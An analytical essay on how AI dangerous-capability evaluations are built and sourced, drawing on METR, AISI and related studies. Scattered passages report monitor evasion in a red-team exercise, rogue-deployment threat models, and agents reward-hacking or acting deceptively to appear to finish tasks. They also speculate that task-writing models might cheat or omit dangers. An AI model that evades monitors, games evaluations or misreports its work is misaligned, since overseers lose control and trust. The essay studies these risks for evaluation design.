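Evidence suggests that AI capabilities improve at different rates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that the acceleration might not extend to work that is harder to check. It did not see the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that has not been the focus of recent training, though it had too little data to be confident. Improvement also depends on what companies choose to train. A company that trained a model to make sales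 calls might make it considerably more persuasive without changing its software score.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted. Naam's benchmark figures were converted from a broader index of AI capabilities, not measured by METR, so the conversion may explain part of the gap. But if the gap really is growing, AI is improving faster on benchmark tasks than on everyday research work.

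### Trend and level

A skewed suite, like slow baseliners, can make time horizons too long without changing their doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in estimates of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those estimates as large as the typical difference between people could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, that could change the doubling time too, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether it had.

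This supports METR's long-run forecast, but a decision to release a model depends on the level, and on the level for a particular danger.

Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equal improvements either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model whose time horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. An evaluator who sees a sudden jump should check which part of the scale it covers before treating it as a jump in danger.

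### Ruling danger in and ruling it out

Evaluators need only one convincing demonstration to show that a model is dangerous, and a skewed suite can provide it as well as a balanced one. They can also use evidence from outside the suite. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and received private information about how the companies used them. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

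Ruling danger out is harder, because evaluators have to consider every way a model could cause harm. Suppose there are ten ways, and a suite tests six of them perfectly and finds nothing. If each of the other four independently has a 10% chance of being within the model's abilities, the chance that at least one of them is within reach is:

1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 34%

This is less worrying when the skills are related. If failure on the six tested ways reduced the chance for each of the others from 10% to 3%, the total would fall to about 11%. Few people have measured how far failure in one domain should lower an evaluator's estimate for another.

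Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because of the models' knowledge of chemical, biological and similar weapons. The companies could neither prove nor rule out that the models were dangerous in this way. Treating an untested danger as possible is sensible when safeguards are easy to add, but a company that did so for every gap in its evaluations would never release a model.

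METR has also tried to rule out danger by extrapolating trends. When it assessed GPT-5, it concluded that further incremental development was very unlikely to lead to automated AI research or rogue replication without a dramatic break in the trend. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extended that assessment to the next six months.

Such a forecast needs a large safety margin. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow 3.2-fold in six months. If the measured level could also be too low by a factor of 2.3, as in ErnestScribbler's analysis, a model's measured time horizon would have to be no more than about a seventh of the dangerous level when tested. That margin doesn't allow for acceleration, and well-informed people have recently underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalled predicting in January that the longest software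 time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By November, the best models had reached roughly 40 hours on METR's expanded suite. Evaluators can't make this calculation for persuasion or fraud if the suite has no such tasks, because they have no measured level to start from.

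## Commissioned experts, in-house teams and AI-written tasks

If an open call brings in no fraud tasks, the evaluator can hire specialists to write them, ask its own staff, or use an AI model. It can also ask the company that built the model being tested for evidence that tasks wouldn't provide.

| Source | Who chooses the risks | Who can contribute | Known cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
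| Open call | The evaluator, through its criteria | Anyone who sees the call and can build a task | $3,000 for a ten-hour task at METR, before bonuses | Threats that contributors don't know about or can't afford to build |
| Commissioned experts | The evaluator, through the contract | The winning bidder and anyone it hires | £5 million for AISI's partner, including research | Threats outside the contract or the experts' field |
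| In-house team | The evaluator's staff | The same staff | About $5 million a year for METR's work on capabilities | Threats that colleagues with similar careers overlook |
| AI model | Whoever writes the prompt, or the model | The model | Little to draft a task, more to check it | Threats the model can't imagine |
| Company information | The evaluator asks, and the company decides what to share | The company's staff | Staff time on both sides | Whatever the company doesn't record or won't disclose |

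### Hiring experts

AISI's July 2025 contract went to Rethink Priorities UK and was worth £5 million, twice the initial estimate, according to Find a Tender. AISI wanted research and evaluations to help decision-makers understand AI security risks, their impacts and possible mitigations. The public notice covers cyber and autonomous capabilities but doesn't give technical requirements or the number of tasks. AISI scored bids 70% on quality, 20% on price and 10% on social value. It received 18 bids through an existing government purchasing system for AI services, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations.

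The same money would have bought 333 tasks at £15,000 each, the top of AISI's usual bounty range. Unlike a bounty, a contract lets the evaluator vet the people involved, keep a dangerous task confidential, and pay for months of work before there is anything to test. Experts on contract also don't risk working for nothing, which could make them more willing to work on unfamiliar threats. AISI has not published enough to show whether it used its contract in these ways.

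Hiring a partner doesn't necessarily widen the pool. Rethink Priorities has its roots in effective altruism, and METR's call appeared on that movement's forum. Rethink Priorities could hire fraud investigators or network defenders, but only if someone there realised they were needed.

### Experts who direct other writers

Experts can also improve a suite without writing any of it, by reviewing contributors' submissions and steering them towards the gaps. *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (Parrish, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested this on language data. Crowdworkers read short texts from Slate magazine and wrote sentences that were definitely correct, possibly correct or definitely incorrect. One group of 37 worked without expert help. A second group of 30 followed constraints that linguists updated every week, and a third of 32 followed the same constraints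 and could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

The experiment ran for five weekly rounds. After each one, the linguists trained models on the sentences and looked for annotation artifacts and other weaknesses. They then banned another five to seven words that gave away the answer, and offered 5 to 10 cents extra for optional challenges. One challenge was to write a sentence without using any of the text's nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs, so that a model couldn't rely on matching words.

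The linguists made the test harder. A model trained on MNLI scored 87% on sentences from the first group, which had no help, 82% on the second group's and 84% on the third's. The answers in the linguists' groups were also harder to guess without seeing the original texts. But models trained on those groups' sentences did no better on tests from other sources than models trained on the first group's. The chatroom nearly doubled the experts' workload and brought no measurable benefit. Including the experts' time, a sentence written with their help cost 31% more than one from the first group, or 59% more when the chatroom was used.

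The gap in difficulty is less clear than the final scores suggest, because the groups already differed before the linguists got involved. In the first round, the model scored 84%, 82% and 86% for the three groups. By the end, its score had risen by three points for the first group, stayed the same for the second and fallen by two for the third, which used the chatroom. The chatroom may therefore have helped, but the experiment had only one group per method, which is too few to tell.

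The lack of wider improvement matters less for a dangerous capability evaluation, because evaluators want the tasks for testing, not training. If an expert notices that nobody has written a task about stolen accounts and contributors then write some, the suite is better. But Parrish and colleagues found improvements only where the linguists had looked for problems, so a network security expert in the same role would probably improve the hacking tasks but not the fraud tasks.

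### What staff can build

For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR used eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. An outsider could hardly have written the hacking challenge, because they would have needed to know how METR's systems work, which METR has good reason to keep private, and only METR could authorise the attack.

Staff can also judge work that has no single right answer, a kind of task that METR's bounty criteria discouraged. In a study of 18 real software tasks, METR found that agents often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it was, because of poor tests, formatting or general quality. An automatic test of whether the code worked would have passed it. When Claude Mythos 5 attempted an open-ended research task, METR saw it choose poor measures of success and prioritize the wrong information.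 A scoring function that checked only the final number might have missed both mistakes.

The new challenges also restored some of the adversarial elements that METR's public call had left out. The call's suggested replacements for persuasion and hacking tasks had removed the opponent. In 2026, METR found that agents were significantly weaker on challenges that required stealth, strategic judgement or anticipating an adversary. The bounty's criteria would have made this difference hard to detect, although eight challenges are too few to measure its size.

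The other advantage is a level of access that no company is likely to give a bounty contributor. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving AI model to test the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also been reading the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models, whose reasoning companies can monitor, would find it very hard to do the same.

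Staff can also make very long tasks from existing material. In MirrorCode, which METR developed with Epoch AI, agents must recreate a complex program in a different programming language, without seeing its source code. Current agents complete some tasks that would take a person weeks. The original program shows what the copy should do, so the evaluators don't need to pay someone to write a solution.

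Tasks built in-house can also be flawed. METR built RE-Bench itself, yet o3 reward-hacked far more often there than on HCAST. Staff who work closely together may make the same assumptions about what an agent will try, so their tasks need attack tests before acceptance as much as outside contributors' tasks do.

In-house staff are also a narrow pool. Between March and June 2026, METR hired researchers from top PhD programmes and took on some of its strongest infrastructure contractors full-time. These hires make sense for an organisation that studies AI research, but few of them are likely to have investigated a bank fraud. METR's recent tests reflect this. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 with five tasks, it focused on whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. METR's staff are well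 placed to test that risk because they do similar work.

METR told potential donors in its *Progress Report* that its capabilities work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. That sum covers research as well as tasks, but it is many times what the bounty had paid out. An in-house team is therefore an expensive way to get tasks in a field that nobody on the staff knows.

### When a model writes the tests

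AI could make tasks much cheaper to write. In the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But Newsroom America reported that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Both results can be true if a design can clear the bar and still not be worth using, although the press accounts do not define the bar. Faisal adds that METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

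Even a model that designs good evaluations could build its own blind spots into the suite. Evaluators usually want proof that a task is possible. If the model has to supply that proof by solving the task, the suite will contain nothing the model can't do. Every model at least as capable could then pass every task, so the suite couldn't distinguish a slightly better model from a far more dangerous one.

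Weaknesses in predicting how other people would react could do more damage. A model that is bad at predicting how a suspicious bank employee would react will probably write a task in which the employee is easy to fool. Another model with the same weakness could fool that employee and score well, raising a false alarm. If the model writing the task also omits a test of whether the agent hides its tracks, a newer model that is good at this would get no credit for it, and the result would be falsely reassuring.

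Adding AI-written tasks to human-written ones covers more risks only if the AI produces ideas that people miss. Suppose there are 100 ways to cause harm, and people and a model each list 60. If the lists are independent, together they should cover about 84. But models are trained largely on what people have written, so the lists will probably overlap more. If they share 50 ideas, they cover only 70. A second model from another company would add even less if it had been trained on much the same text.

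A model might also cheat when writing tasks. METR found that agents facing hard work routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish it or appear to finish it. An agent asked to write a difficult task might therefore submit one that only looks difficult. An agent could also deliberately leave a danger out of the suite, which would be worse, but there is less reason to expect this. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

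Producing drafts faster also doesn't help much if checking them is the bottleneck, as METR said it was for its bounty. If one draft in 50 were usable and each took two hours to check, reviewers would spend 100 hours on every task they accepted. A more promising arrangement is for a person who knows the danger to choose the threat and describe the opponent, and for a model to write the code. A fraud investigator could then contribute without learning Docker, and the model would do the part of the job it does best.

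### Evidence from the company

When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it used its own tests only to complement what Anthropic had told it in a questionnaire and an interview. The questionnaire covered the model's capabilities and the factors affecting the company's control over it, and the interview was with one member of the Anthropic team that tracks AI research and development. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final version.

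Anthropic then wrote that the findings from METR's external testing were consistent with Anthropic's own view that the models' effect on its research was in line with current trends. This agreement is weaker evidence than an independent finding would be, because METR had relied largely on Anthropic's information. If Anthropic had misjudged how useful the model was to its researchers, METR could easily have repeated the mistake.

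Company information can still support conclusions that tasks can't. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR concluded that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from a company that was actively investigating, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. This conclusion depends on the company's monitoring and response as well as the agents' skills, so a task suite alone could not have established it. METR said its unusually deep access let it state this limit without the caveats its earlier assessments had needed.

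The public can't always check such conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help competitors. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and disclosed which kinds of important evidence it could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about which was right.

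METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies provide access and free use of their models. This removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator that needs a company's cooperation still has a reason to avoid losing it. Internal records are also a poor source on harms outside the company, which may know exactly how its engineers use an agent but very little about how a criminal would use one.

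### Changes to open calls

Open calls are still the only one of these methods that lets an evaluator hear from people it didn't know to ask. Four changes would address faults in the METR and AISI bounties, but experimental evidence supports only one of them, and that evidence comes from language data.

The evaluator could set a quota of tasks for each threat model, which is a specific account of how an AI system could cause harm. It would reserve money for fraud tasks, for example, and not spend it on more software tasks if no fraud tasks arrived. If a quota went unfilled, the evaluator would know where to hire an expert. This proposal would be expensive. If a model fails every task, an evaluator needs 29 independent tasks to be 95% confident that its success rate is below 10%, since 0.9^29 is just under 5%. With METR's full bonus, 29 ten-hour tasks would cost about $130,000 for a single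 threat model. A smaller quota would be better than none, but the evaluator would have to avoid accepting bad tasks to fill it.

Paying for coverage is the change with some experimental support. Parrish and colleagues paid extra for sentences that addressed particular weaknesses, and the groups offered this money wrote harder tests. Those groups also had banned words and expert advice, so the effect of the payments alone is unknown. Workers attempted the paid challenges in only 29% of their sentences, or 21% in the chatroom group, and more than half said they would have done more for higher pay. METR also offered bonuses for unusual and threat-relevant tasks, but did not publish a comparison with a call for tasks that offered no bonuses. For agent tasks, there is also an untested proposal to raise the bonus while a threat has few tasks and lower it as more arrive.

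A limit on tasks per author would stop one person's habits from dominating a suite. If the results of tasks by the same author have a correlation of 0.3, the formula for related tasks gives 100 tasks from ten equally productive authors about as much information as 27 independent ones, and 100 tasks from 50 such authors about as much as 77. But the true correlation is unknown, and a strict limit would turn away good authors just after they had learned the evaluator's format. Applying the limit within each threat model would be better, because the only contributor who understands a neglected danger could then write several tasks about it. This too is only a proposal for agent suites.

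Finally, evaluators could publish how many submissions they rejected, grouped by threat and by reason. Outsiders could then see whether nobody had proposed a persuasion task or whether reviewers had turned down 20 of them. Those two problems call for different remedies. Humanity's Last Exam reports the number of questions left after each stage, so publishing such counts is feasible, but whether it improves coverage is untested. AISI has done something similar for its contract. The public record shows how many organisations bid for it, but not how many people applied for the bounty.
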